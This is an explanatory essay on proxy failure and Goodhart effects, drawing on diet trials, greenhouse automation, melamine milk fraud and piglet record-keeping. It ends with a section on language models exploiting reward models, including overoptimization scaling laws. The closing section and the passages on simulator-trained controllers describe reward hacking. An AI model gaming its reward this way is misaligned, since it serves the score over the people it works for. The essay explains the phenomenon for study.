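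Palatability is harder to assess because researchers use the word in two ways. Some use it to mean how highly people rate the food. Those ratings barely differed between the diets in the Hall and Restructure trials, so they can't explain most of the results. Liking still affects how much people eat, since Restructure participants ate more of the meals they liked on either diet. Others define palatability by a food's composition. Hall told CSPI, an American consumer group, that he suspected "hyperpalatable" foods played a role, meaning foods with certain compositions, such as being high in both fat and sugar. A diet can contain many of these foods without getting higher ratings.

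Hall's group designed a second trial to separate these effects. It enrolled 66 people and finished in August 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*. The trial compared an unprocessed diet with three ultra-processed ones: one high in both energy density and hyperpalatable foods, one high only in energy density, and one low in both. If people ate much less on the third ultra-processed diet than on the other two, processing alone would be unlikely to explain overeating. If they still ate more on it than on the unprocessed diet, some other property of ultra-processed food, possibly its texture, would have to play a role.

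For now, energy density and eating speed have the best experimental support as explanations for overeating. None of these trials shows that processing makes people overeat when the food has the same energy density, texture and nutrients.

### Whose goal the liking score misses

A company that wants sales may be satisfied with its taste tests. People rarely buy a snack again if they dislike it, and someone who eats an extra 500 kcal a day has to buy the extra food. If the product harms buyers' health, most of the burden falls on them and on whoever pays for their medical care, so the company may still meet its own goal.

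The buyer may have accepted a trade-off too. Hall and colleagues estimated that the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 a week for the ultra-processed meals and $151 for the unprocessed ones. Ultra-processed food also keeps well and takes little time to prepare. A parent with little money or time may reasonably choose it knowing that other food would be healthier. But buyers can't knowingly accept an effect they don't notice, and participants in Restructure ate 369 kcal more on the fast diet without feeling noticeably fuller.

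The liking score fails as a proxy for someone who wants food to be both enjoyable and healthy, such as a school caterer. The caterer could add a sugar penalty to the score, much as breeders add fertility to an index. If the penalty is 0.3 liking points for each percentage point of sugar, the best recipe for the lemonade has 9 per cent sugar instead of 11. The caterer would still have to measure fullness and total intake, because people may eat more of one recipe than another even when both have the same sugar content and liking score.

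Changing the texture of food is, in principle, a cheap remedy. The ingredients for the slow and fast Restructure diets cost almost the same, at 37 and 36 euros a day, and people liked both equally. A company could therefore make its food slower to eat without doing worse in taste tests, but it would have little commercial reason to do so if customers then bought less.

### The taste for sugar

Some people argue that the pleasure of eating is itself a proxy. When sugar was scarce, sweet foods such as fruit and honey were usually worth eating, so evolution favoured people who sought them out. Now that sugar is cheap, the same preference can lead people to eat far too much of it.

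Suppose the benefit of eating s grams of sugar a day is s − 0.01s², in arbitrary units. The benefit rises from 9 at 10 g to 16 at 20 g, so someone who never finds more than 20 g benefits most from eating all of it. It peaks at 50 g and falls to zero at 100 g. A desire for more sugar that evolved when sugar was scarce therefore tracks the benefit at low intakes but not above 50 g, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

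One objection is that sweetness is still an accurate sign of calories when it comes from sugar. On this view, the proxy still works, but the extra calories in a modern snack cake, which would have benefited our ancestors, are no longer useful. The reply is that people produce so much sugar because they like it, so pursuing sweetness has itself raised their intake past the point where more calories help. Artificial sweeteners are a simpler case because they supply sweetness without the calories, just as a packer can redden a tomato without ripening it.

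The bliss point complicates this account, because people's liking for a food rises with its sugar content only up to that point. Lemonade can be too sweet, and Google's tasters preferred cookies with less sugar than the classic recipe. But the limit applies to how sweet each mouthful is, so someone can drink three glasses of lemonade at the bliss point and get far more sugar than from one glass that is too sweet.

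Sugar also can't explain the result of the Hall trial, because participants ate about the same amount on both diets, 93 g a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 g on the other. The extra calories came from fat and from carbohydrates other than sugar. The evolutionary argument could extend to a taste for energy-rich food in general, but these trials measured what people ate over a few weeks, so they can't test how human tastes evolved.

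## Automated control of greenhouses and food factories

Food factories use *control loops* for much of the work of keeping a product consistent. A sensor estimates a property of the food, such as its moisture, colour or fat content, and a controller adjusts the machinery to keep the estimate at a chosen value, the *set point*. The controller responds only to the estimate, so if the sensor becomes inaccurate, the product can change while the reading stays at the set point.

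Growers have long chosen the set points for greenhouse computers. Newer programs calculate the set points to maximise profit, so someone has to write the objective as a formula. This makes it easier to see what the formula leaves out.

### Drying milk powder

Laboratory tests for moisture are often too slow to steer a dryer. *Accuracy Improvement of In-line Near-Infrared Spectroscopic Moisture Monitoring* reports that a test on drug granules takes 20 to 30 minutes, even with the instrument next to the dryer. A near-infrared sensor takes a reading in a fraction of a second. *Application of Near-Infrared Spectroscopy in Moisture Detection of Carrot Slices During Freeze-Drying* explains that water absorbs near-infrared light at certain wavelengths, so wetter material absorbs more of it. To turn absorption into a moisture figure, technicians perform a *calibration*, in which they test samples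 in the laboratory and fit a statistical model that predicts the results from the light the samples reflect.

*Direct Determination of Moisture in Powder Milk Using Near Infrared Spectroscopy* tested a low-cost instrument on five samples of milk powder. The instrument overestimated moisture in all five, by 0.11 percentage points on average and 0.41 at most. Five samples are too few to show a consistent bias, but such a bias would matter in a control loop.

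Suppose a dryer has a set point of 4 per cent moisture, and every minute the controller calculates

new heat = old heat + k × (reading − 4)

where k is a positive constant. The heat stops changing only when the reading is 4. If the reading equals the true moisture plus an error b, the true moisture settles at 4 − b. Random errors largely cancel out from one minute to the next, but a lasting error passes straight into the product.

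Suppose a film of powder builds up on the sensor's window and lowers the reading by 0.1 percentage points a week. The controller makes the powder wetter to keep the reading at 4 per cent, so after five weeks the powder contains 4.5 per cent water while the chart in the control room still shows a flat line at 4. Without the controller, the chart would have shown the moisture falling, and an operator might have investigated.

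This example is hypothetical, but the causes of drift are well known. The review *Non-Destructive Sensing and Intelligent Quality Prediction During Fruit Drying* lists condensation and deposits on the window as causes, and says that heat and humidity speed up drift. A change in the product can have a similar effect. *Quality-Oriented Smart Sensing and Sensing-to-Control Pathways Across the Mechanized Forage Production Chain* reports that electrical moisture sensors in forage also respond to density, temperature and contact pressure.

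A small drift can put many more batches over a limit if the company aims close to it. Suppose milk powder may contain up to 5 per cent water, and the company aims for 4.5 because water is cheaper than milk. If batches vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about 0.6 per cent of them exceed the limit, and a drift of 0.3 points raises that share to 16 per cent.

### Checking the finished product

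Laboratory tests are too slow to control the dryer, but they can correct the sensor's drift, which takes weeks. Staff test a few samples a day, compare the results with the sensor's readings, and adjust the calibration by the average difference. If the differences for single samples have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the average of four has a standard error of 0.1, so a drift of 0.3 would be noticeable. The laboratory and the sensor must also use the same definition of moisture content, because forage with 20 g of water in every 100 g is 20 per cent water by wet weight but 25 per cent by dry weight.

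Automated measurement often works very well with regular checks. *In-Line Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Gives Rapid and Precise Assessment of Product Quality* describes a commercial dairy that mounted a sensor above its conveyor belt. The sensor took four readings a second as 20 kg blocks of cheese passed, and the readings revealed previously unknown sources of variation. *Impact of Quality Improvement and Milling Innovations on Durum Wheat* describes a system for flour mills that measures moisture, protein and ash while a camera looks for dark specks. Operators can use the system to detect a torn sieve early.

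Checking the sensor is enough in these cases because moisture or protein is close to what the producer wants to control, but it is not enough when the measured property stands in for something else. The fruit-drying review describes a system for drying jujubes (Chinese dates) that used a camera's measurement of redness as a proxy for vitamin C and sugar. That system only monitored the fruit. If a controller also adjusted the dryer to reach a target redness, it might settle on a temperature that gave the right colour but destroyed more of the vitamin. The camera could still measure colour accurately, so only a laboratory test for vitamin C would reveal the problem.

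### Cameras trained on human grades

Machines can also learn to grade food from pictures that people have labelled. Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues (2023), in *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*, mention a 2017 neural network that sorted lettuces into "good" and "reject". A grader trained on human labels learns to predict the label a person would give. If its developers test it on more human labels, they measure how well it agrees with people, which may differ from how well it identifies food that is good to eat.

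A sorting machine trained on human decisions can be stricter than the people it learned from. Suppose three quarters of human graders reject apples with harmless rough patches on the skin. A program trained to make as few errors as possible will reject every such apple, because rejection matches the graders' labels 75 per cent of the time. A human crew would let a quarter of them through. Training averages out disagreements between graders, but it turns a prejudice that most of them share into a fixed rule. To find the mistake, the company would have to cut open and taste some of the rejected apples.

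### The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

Wageningen University & Research (WUR) has held four editions of a contest in which teams grow a crop remotely with the help of algorithms. Each edition used six greenhouse compartments of 96 m², five for the teams and one for comparison. The goal was always a high net profit, but the crop and the price formula changed.

| Edition | Crop | How quality affected the price | Winner |
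|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cucumber | Fruit weight and visible defects | Sonoma |
| 2019–20 | Cherry tomato | Brix, a measure of dissolved sugar | Automatoes |
| 2022 | Lettuce | Head weight and visible defects | Koala |
| 2024 | Dwarf tomato | Ripeness and dry matter | IDEAS |

In the cucumber edition, net profit counted for 50 per cent of the score, a jury's opinion of the algorithm for 30 per cent and resource use for 20 per cent. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019) report in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* that the Sonoma team made €24.78 per square metre, 17 per cent more than the expert growers in the sixth compartment. The other four teams made less than the growers. Sonoma used more artificial light than the growers, which paid off partly because electricity was cheap.

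All five teams made a higher net profit than the growers in the second edition. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports net profits of €6.86 per square metre for the winner and €3.10 for the growers. These figures are lower than the income minus the costs in the same table, but the growers come last either way. The growers ran only one compartment, which is a small sample of what expert growers can do. They doubled the number of stems near the end, which increased the harvest but gave them the highest labour costs. The teams also kept people involved in their decisions, so the result does not show that an algorithm alone can beat a grower.

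The team Digilog, third in the published profit ranking, grew the tomatoes with the best flavour scores. The winner's tomatoes had average flavour overall but were good early in the season, when prices were highest. The formula put a price on sugar and the teams knew the prices, so this was a trade-off rather than a proxy failure. The growers' tomatoes mostly scored low on flavour, so automation did not make the crop blander.

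In the lettuce edition of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a head of at least 250 g earned €0.50 and one of 220 to 250 g earned €0.40, while lighter or visibly deformed heads could not be sold. Koala won without LED lamps and saved on heat and carbon dioxide, according to HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

### The dwarf tomatoes

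The 2024 edition comes closest to a documented case of an automated food system that met its target without serving its purpose. Shops sell dwarf tomatoes as potted plants, and their value comes from how they look. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers had no clear way to measure ornamental value, so they based the price on the weight of ripe fruit, with a premium for dry matter. They priced a plant at zero if less than a third of its fruit was red.

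The score was the profit per square metre per day:

(income per pot − costs per pot) × average pots per m² / days

IDEAS won by keeping its plants close together until late in the season. It averaged 39.7 pots per square metre, compared with 23 to 33 in the other compartments. Its profit was €0.34 per square metre per day, nearly twice that of the runner-up.

By the time the IDEAS algorithm set a wider spacing, its plants had stretched towards the light and become so entangled that staff had trouble separating them. Maree and colleagues describe yellow lower leaves in several compartments, and thin stems that made plants unstable and hard to move. They say these problems mattered little in the experiment because they "were not part of the cultivation objective". In WUR's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), Maree notes that growers normally space plants out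 partly to keep them in a good shape, but that this was unnecessary for a good yield.

The formula valued an IDEAS pot at €1.80. If shops had paid about 30 cents less for a misshapen plant, and the runner-up's price had stayed the same, IDEAS would have lost its lead. Nobody sold the plants or scored their appearance, so we don't know whether the price would have dropped that much.

Whether the proxy failed depends on whether the customer wants the plant or the fruit, because the organisers also wanted to test dwarf plants as a way of producing cherry tomatoes. Dense planting worked well for fruit production. IDEAS's yield was equivalent to 45 kg per square metre per year, compared with about 30 kg for ordinary cherry tomatoes in lit greenhouses, and the plant's shape matters only if it interferes with growing or picking the fruit.

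In other respects, the algorithms did not optimise the written objective well enough. The price stopped rising at 150 g of ripe fruit per pot, but every algorithm harvested only once the plants had at least 219 g. Harvesting 5 to 11 days earlier would have raised profits by 17 per cent for IDEAS and 50 per cent for the runner-up. Some delay was sensible, because an overhead camera missed much of the lower fruit and harvesting too early cost more than harvesting too late.

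Sensors also caused problems. One team based irrigation on the weight of a group of pots. When the plants' spacing changed, so did the number of pots on the scale, which led the algorithm to stop watering until people intervened. The same team later overrode its harvest date because its vision system had trouble with how the camera showed red. The comparison compartment used the organisers' own algorithm, so this edition does not show how well expert growers would have done.

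### Controllers trained in simulators

*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward. Training may take thousands of trials, and a real crop takes months to grow, so researchers usually train greenhouse controllers in a simulator.

The reward is often the value of the crop minus the cost of heating, lighting and carbon dioxide. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning (2026)* uses this formula for tomatoes. Its simulator does not include the effect of disease on yield, so the paper adds penalties for letting temperature, humidity or carbon dioxide leave an acceptable range.

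A penalty works like a price, and the controller may choose to pay it. Suppose an hour of excessive humidity carries a penalty of 2 cents, and preventing it would cost 3 cents in heating. The controller will accept the humidity. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (2026)* keeps the profit from a lettuce crop separate from the cost of climate violations. In the usual form of this method, the program adjusts the price of violations, λ, after each round of training:

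new λ = max(0, old λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the total violation, d is the amount allowed and η sets the step size. The penalty per unit of violation rises until the controller stays within the allowed amount, much as a breeder's restricted index holds fertility constant whatever weight on fertility that implies. Someone still has to choose limits that protect the crop.

This lettuce controller also receives the crop's dry weight at every step. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control (2025)* points out that expert growers have no direct access to this figure in a real greenhouse, so they would have to estimate it.

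A controller trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, because training favours actions whose profit the simulator overstates. The controller may also learn to choose greenhouse conditions for which nobody has checked the simulator. Suppose it saves €1 per square metre on heating by keeping the vents closed and the air damp. If this adds a 20 per cent risk of a disease that costs €10 per square metre, the grower loses €1 per square metre on average, but a simulator that leaves out disease shows a gain of €1.

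This example is constructed, but disease did affect one team in the cucumber edition, the Croperators. They had used their fogging system heavily in October. In November, small spots of fungal disease appeared, and the team was advised to lower the humidity. They turned off the fogging and opened the vents while keeping the heating pipes hot, and their heating use rose steeply. The organisers' simulated training data left out pests and diseases, so a controller could not have learned from it that damp air carried this risk.

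Simulators can also get the climate badly wrong. Bie, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, compared a popular simulator with records from four compartments in the cherry tomato edition. Adjusting the simulator to fit the records reduced its carbon dioxide error by 63 to 113 parts per million in three compartments and by 1,759 in the fourth. The original error there must have been at least as large, although daytime levels in the experiment were mostly between 600 and 900. The adjustment increased the temperature error in the fourth compartment by 0.8°C.

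The rewards also changed, from about 169 points for controllers trained in the original simulator to about 89 for those trained in the adjusted one. A simulated score is therefore weak evidence of what a controller would earn in a real greenhouse.

There is less evidence from real crops. In the 2018 contest, the team iGrow trained its reinforcement-learning controller in a simulator and then used it to grow cucumbers. It made a profit of €20.03 per square metre, about 5 per cent less than the growers, and only one other team, Sonoma, made more. Training in a simulator evidently did not prevent the controller from growing a profitable crop, but the result does not show how much that training contributed, because the controller could keep learning during the contest and experts decided how to prune the leaves.

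Bie and colleagues propose splitting the reward into parts, such as temperature, humidity and lighting, so that a grower can see what contributes to a controller's score. They also used these parts to score records from real greenhouses, to see whether compartments with higher scores had higher yields. The rank correlation was 0.83 for cucumbers, but with only six compartments, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. It was 0.20 for cherry tomatoes and 0.03 for dwarf tomatoes. A controller could therefore score well on these parts without growing more tomatoes. Bie and colleagues recommend greenhouse trials before anyone claims higher yields.

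## Cheating on food tests and farm records

A seller whose income depends on a test may look for ways to make it give a false result. This is called adversarial Goodhart. The worst recorded case in food involved melamine, an industrial chemical that registers as protein in a standard laboratory test.

### How laboratories measure protein

The traditional test is the *Kjeldahl method*. A technician heats the food in sulphuric acid with a catalyst, which breaks down the protein and turns its nitrogen into ammonium sulphate. *Authentication of protein, fat, carbohydrates, and total energy* describes the remaining steps. The technician adds alkali, distils the released ammonia into boric acid, and calculates the amount of nitrogen from how much hydrochloric acid is needed to neutralise the solution.

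The technician then multiplies the nitrogen content by the usual factor of 6.25 to estimate protein. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, lists a factor of 6.38 for milk, because milk protein is only about 15.7 per cent nitrogen.

*Protein Determination* calls the assumptions behind the nitrogen-to-protein conversion factor of 6.25 "quite rough". The nitrogen content of protein varies from food to food, and foods also contain nitrogen in non-protein compounds such as urea, ammonia and nitrate.

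This does little harm in unadulterated milk. *Voltamperometric Discrimination of Urea and Melamine Adulterated Skimmed Milk Powder* reports that milk naturally contains 180 to 400 mg of urea per kilogram, which makes up about 55 per cent of its non-protein nitrogen. These figures imply that non-protein nitrogen adds 1 to 2 g of apparent protein to a kilogram of milk, which contains about 32 g of protein. All unadulterated milk has a similar surplus, so a dairy can still use the test to compare its suppliers.

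In *Converting Nitrogen into Protein*, Mariotti, Tomé and Mirand (2008) object that when people multiply nitrogen by 6.25 for every food, "protein" is "simply nitrogen expressed using a different unit". A cheat can exploit this by adding the cheapest source of nitrogen.

### How melamine hides water

Melamine is 67 per cent nitrogen by weight, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Dossier02 Melamine* (2024), about four times as much as protein. In the milk test, one gram therefore counts as

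1 g × 0.67 × 6.38 ≈ 4.3 g of protein

Suppose a dealer has 100 litres of milk with 32 g of protein per litre and adds 15 litres of water. The protein falls to 27.8 g per litre, and a buyer who tests the milk will notice. If the dealer also adds 1 g of melamine per litre, the test gives 32.1 g. The dealer can now sell 115 litres as ordinary milk after adding 115 g of a cheap chemical.

A milk buyer who pays by volume alone encourages dealers to add water. Testing for protein should prevent this, but it also gives a dishonest dealer a reason to add nitrogen.

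How the buyer pays affects how much melamine the dealer adds. If the buyer pays for each gram of protein, every extra gram of melamine brings in more money, and some readings may become suspiciously high. If the buyer only rejects milk below a minimum, the dealer needs just enough melamine to pass. Rejecting impossibly high readings would have protected the flour buyer in the earlier example, but it would not catch this milk, because 32.1 g is a normal result.

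### Pet food in 2007

On 15 March 2007, the manufacturer Menu Foods told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that 14 animals had died after eating its pet food. Nine of them were cats in the company's taste trials. Companies later recalled more than 150 brands, according to the FDA's *Pet Food Recall/Contaminated Feed* (2007).

By 26 April, the agency had received over 17,000 complaints, including reports of about 1,950 dead cats and 2,200 dead dogs (figures reproduced in a revised import alert, FDA 2009). It could not confirm the numbers because no surveillance network tracks illness in pets, and a complaint alone is not enough to link a death to a product.

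The FDA traced the melamine to Chinese products sold as wheat gluten and rice protein concentrate. Gluten is the main protein in wheat, and manufacturers extract it by wetting flour and separating out the starch. The "gluten" was ordinary wheat flour mixed with melamine, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Judge sentences importers of melamine-contaminated ingredients* (2010). Flour is only about a tenth protein, so it takes several kilograms of flour to make one kilogram of gluten. Each 1% of melamine by weight in the mixture adds about 4 percentage points to the protein reading.

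US prosecutors alleged that the melamine was added to meet the protein content specified in the contract, according to 6abc's *3 companies indicted over contaminated pet food*. In 2007 the FDA had not been able to establish who made the product. The indictment the following year alleged that the supplier, Xuzhou Anying, added the melamine, according to CBS News. The Chinese government said the supplier had declared the shipments as a non-food product, which exempted them from mandatory inspection.

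The FDA (2008) put the shipments at more than 800 tons, worth nearly $850,000. A US judge later fined the importer, ChemNutra, $25,000 and its two executives $5,000 each. American and Canadian companies that had supplied, made or sold the affected products settled a lawsuit for $24 million. Companies that had bought the ingredient or sold food made from it therefore bore much of the cost of the fraud.

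### Infant formula in 2008

The contamination of Chinese milk began at collecting stations, where people diluted raw milk with water and then added melamine to restore its apparent protein content, as Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues (2009) report in *The Melamine Incident*. *Long-term follow-up of nephrotoxicity in rats administered both melamine and cyanuric acid* gives the purpose as reaching "satisfactory protein concentrations". A station had a financial reason to raise the reading, whether it earned a higher price for protein or only avoided having its milk rejected.

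By 1 December 2008, China's Ministry of Health had counted 294,000 affected children, of whom 51,900 had gone to hospital and six had died. The true number of cases was probably higher, because many children with kidney or bladder stones had no symptoms. Investigators found melamine in the powdered infant formula of 22 manufacturers.

Sanlu was the worst-affected brand. Of 40 Sanlu powders collected from children's homes, 93 per cent contained melamine, with a median of 1,900 mg per kilogram. That amount adds only about 0.8 percentage points to the powder's apparent protein, but infants fed on such formula took in an estimated 40 to 120 times the tolerable daily dose. According to Gossner and colleagues, melamine seems to do harm only when it becomes concentrated enough to form crystals in the urinary tract. Traces would probably have been harmless, but they would have raised the protein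 reading too little to be worth adding.

The pet-food case had already led China to ban melamine in food and step up inspections of plant proteins, according to a news report that the FDA cited. Within about eight months, parents were complaining to Sanlu about sick babies. Melamine was now in a food that inspectors were not checking for it.

Even after Sanlu detected melamine with better tests in June 2008, it did not tell the local government until August, and the provincial government did not learn of it until 9 September. The company had strong commercial reasons to keep the result quiet.

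### Tests for melamine, and what they miss

Regulators responded by testing for melamine itself. The FDA uses a method that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by their mass. It can detect 0.25 mg of melamine in a kilogram of formula, according to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. The FDA's *Import Alert 99-30* (2026) still allows officials to hold Chinese milk products at the border until a laboratory shows that they contain no melamine or cyanuric acid, a related compound. Importers can also get the products released by proving that they contain no milk.

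Some countries initially demanded that food contain no melamine at all. This was impractical because traces get into food from packaging, tableware and pesticides. When Canadian authorities tested 80 local infant formulas, they found melamine in 60, but never more than 0.35 mg per kilogram.

In 2010 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted melamine limits of 1 mg per kilogram for powdered infant formula and 2.5 mg for other food and animal feed. WHO's *International experts limit melamine levels in food* (2010) explains that the limits are meant to separate unavoidable traces from deliberate adulteration. They are not legally binding, but a country can use them to refuse imports. FAO's *UN strengthens regulations on melamine, seafood, melons, dried figs and labelling* (2012) reports that the commission set a limit of 0.15 mg for liquid infant formula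 two years later.

These limits leave almost no room for profitable cheating. At 1 mg per kilogram, melamine raises the apparent protein content by about 0.0004 percentage points. To hide a useful amount of water, a dealer would have to add hundreds of times the permitted amount.

However, a dealer can switch to another source of nitrogen, such as urea, which has also turned up as an adulterant in dairy products. Urea is about 47 per cent nitrogen, so one gram counts as 3 g of protein. A test designed to detect melamine and cyanuric acid would miss it.

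Regulators can't ban urea from milk, because cows produce it naturally, but they could set a limit at the top of the natural range. A dealer whose milk contained 180 mg per kilogram could still add urea up to a limit of 400 mg, but would gain only about 0.7 g of apparent protein per kilogram, enough to hide roughly 2 per cent of added water. The limit would greatly reduce the profit from adding urea, though the dealer could still try a third compound.

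A broader solution is to separate the protein before measuring its nitrogen. In *Amino Acid Composition of Milk from Cow, Sheep and Goat*, researchers removed the fat from milk and added trichloroacetic acid, which makes proteins clump together. They filtered out the clumps and measured the nitrogen in the solid and the liquid separately. Small molecules such as urea stay in the liquid, and melamine should too, so a laboratory could avoid counting them as protein without knowing in advance which compound a cheat had used.

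This takes more work than a single nitrogen test, and it would not catch a dealer who added cheap soya protein, because the solid would still contain real protein, though not the milk protein the buyer had paid for. *Occurrence of Melamine and Cyanuric Acid in Milk*, published in 2025, ranks milk powder as the second most commonly adulterated food after olive oil. It lists the lack of rapid, accessible tests for fraud among the main causes of milk adulteration.

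### Piglets recorded as stillborn

On a farm, the person who records a measurement may also benefit from it. In his Swine Web article, Todd Thurman, the pig consultant who criticised litter-size targets, discusses farms that pay staff a bonus for low *pre-weaning mortality*, the share of live-born piglets that die before weaning. He says staff soon realise that they can record a weak newborn as stillborn. If the piglet dies, its death does not count against them, and if it survives, it makes up for another that died.

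In a hypothetical herd, sows give birth to 1,070 piglets, of which 70 are stillborn. Staff also record 40 weak live-born piglets as stillborn, and 10 of those survive.

| | What happened | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Stillborn | 70 | 110 |
| Born alive | 1,000 | 960 |
| Weaned | 880 | 880 |
| Deaths before weaning | 120 (12%) | 80 (8.3%) |

Mortality appears to have fallen by almost a third, although no more piglets have survived. The farm also seems to have a serious problem with stillbirths. A vet who believed the records might look for difficult births or infections in pregnant sows, when the farm needs to keep weak newborns warm and fed. Thurman says the two problems require completely different diagnoses and treatments. He now asks clients whether they pay such a bonus before he looks at their records.

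Thurman visits many farms and calls the practice "very common", which is useful testimony, but he gives no figures for how often it happens. A farm could check for it by comparing stillbirth rates before and after introducing the bonus. A sudden rise in recorded stillbirths with a matching fall in mortality would be suspicious.

The farm could also pay staff according to the share of all piglets born, alive or dead, that reach weaning. In the example this is 880 out of 1,070, no matter how staff classify the weak piglets. But staff would then lose money over stillbirths they could not have prevented, and they could still improve the figure by leaving some dead piglets out of the records.

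Staff can also earn a bonus without falsifying records. Thurman writes that when farms pay for a high *farrowing rate*, the percentage of mated sows that give birth, an employee may mate only the sows most likely to conceive and ignore others that had an acceptable chance. The farm may then cull sows that could have had litters.

### Why past accuracy is a poor guide

By 2008, food chemists had used standard nitrogen-to-protein factors for 75 years. They had learned from unadulterated samples how much natural variation to expect, but not what would happen once someone could profit by adding nitrogen. The accuracy of a test can change as soon as a payment depends on it, even if the equipment and technicians stay the same.

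A dairy can't correct for fraud the way breeders correct for luck, by shrinking milk records towards the average. A cow's luck doesn't depend on how breeders analyse her records, but dishonest suppliers can respond to a correction. If a dairy subtracted a fixed amount from every protein reading, it would underpay honest suppliers, while dishonest ones could add more melamine to raise their readings again.

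Repeating the test doesn't help either, because ten laboratories that all used the Kjeldahl method would agree closely on the wrong answer. Measuring something else is more useful. The 15 litres of water in the example also dilute the milk's sugar and minerals, so the dealer would have to fake those too. Some cheats do this with "synthetic milk", a mixture that imitates the composition of real milk. Extra measurements make fraud harder and more expensive, but they don't rule it out.

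A dairy that cannot afford to run a detailed test on every load can test a few at random and penalise cheats. Cheating stops paying when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If the extra 15 litres earn the dealer $6 and the dairy tests one load in 200, the penalty for each load caught must exceed $1,200 to make cheating unprofitable on average. The dealer must also be unable to predict which loads the dairy will test, and the test must detect whatever the dealer has added.

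A pig farm can remove the reason to misrecord piglets by ending the mortality bonus. It is harder for a dairy to stop testing for protein, because dealers could then water down the milk without adding melamine to hide it.

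## How trained AI models exploit their reward

Developers usually train a language model first to imitate text and then to earn a high score. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy because the reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons, and because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic check instead, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, but a program can pass the tests without doing what the user needs.

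The model's answers also change during training, so the reward model must score answers that are less and less like the ones it was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this shift among the method's central concerns.

### When the reward leaves something out

A reward can accurately measure everything it includes and still omit things that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this omission does harm. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, a shared resource limits how much these attributes can all increase, and the reward counts only some of them.

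One example is a service that recommends videos. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and the two attributes the reward omits, diversity and well-being, start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the program shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The reward can still rise from 10 to about 14, but only if diversity and well-being fall to zero. The total is then also about 14, less than the original 16, so the designer would have been better off without the program.

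The loss stops there because, with a limit on squares, pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases with no such floor. It requires four things:

- More of any attribute always benefits the person and always uses more of the shared resource.
- The program keeps going until the reward is as high as it can get.
- A large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded.)
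- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the program eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. This happens with any optimisation method and any choice of rewarded attributes that omits at least one. Once the resource is fully used, the program can raise a rewarded attribute only by lowering another, and the reward does not penalise it for lowering the omitted ones. This may benefit the person at first, but later each gain in a rewarded attribute adds less to their utility than the loss in the omitted ones removes.

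The objective in dairy breeding had the same form as the one in this model. American breeders valued both milk and fertility, but their main index left fertility out until 2003, so it gave them no reason to stop selecting for milk as fertility fell.

Dairy breeding fits the theorem less closely in other respects. The theorem assumes a fixed limit on resources, whereas a cow can eat more. In the theorem, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum if the program settles on a final state, but selection for milk seems to have increased the risk of some disorders and reduced the risk of others.

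Fertility also cannot fall without limit while yield keeps rising, because a cow gives milk only after she has calved. The theorem includes no such link between the rewarded and omitted attributes, apart from the shared resource. It also describes what happens eventually, so a breeder in 1965 could not have used it to predict how much fertility the next ten generations would lose. The breeder needed the genetic correlation between yield and fertility to predict that.

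The result therefore gives good reason to distrust an incomplete objective under strong optimisation, but it does not predict the damage well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss by revising the reward as the program runs, as breeders did when they added fertility to the index. Later theory treats the loss as probable rather than certain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that when a program chooses among a very large number of outcomes, a flawed objective leads to catastrophe with high probability.

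### The first careful measurement

Researchers had often seen a model's answers get worse as its reward rose, but measuring the effect takes an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a large reward model. They used this *gold* model, which had 6 billion parameters, to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

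They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, the researchers used the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

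best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

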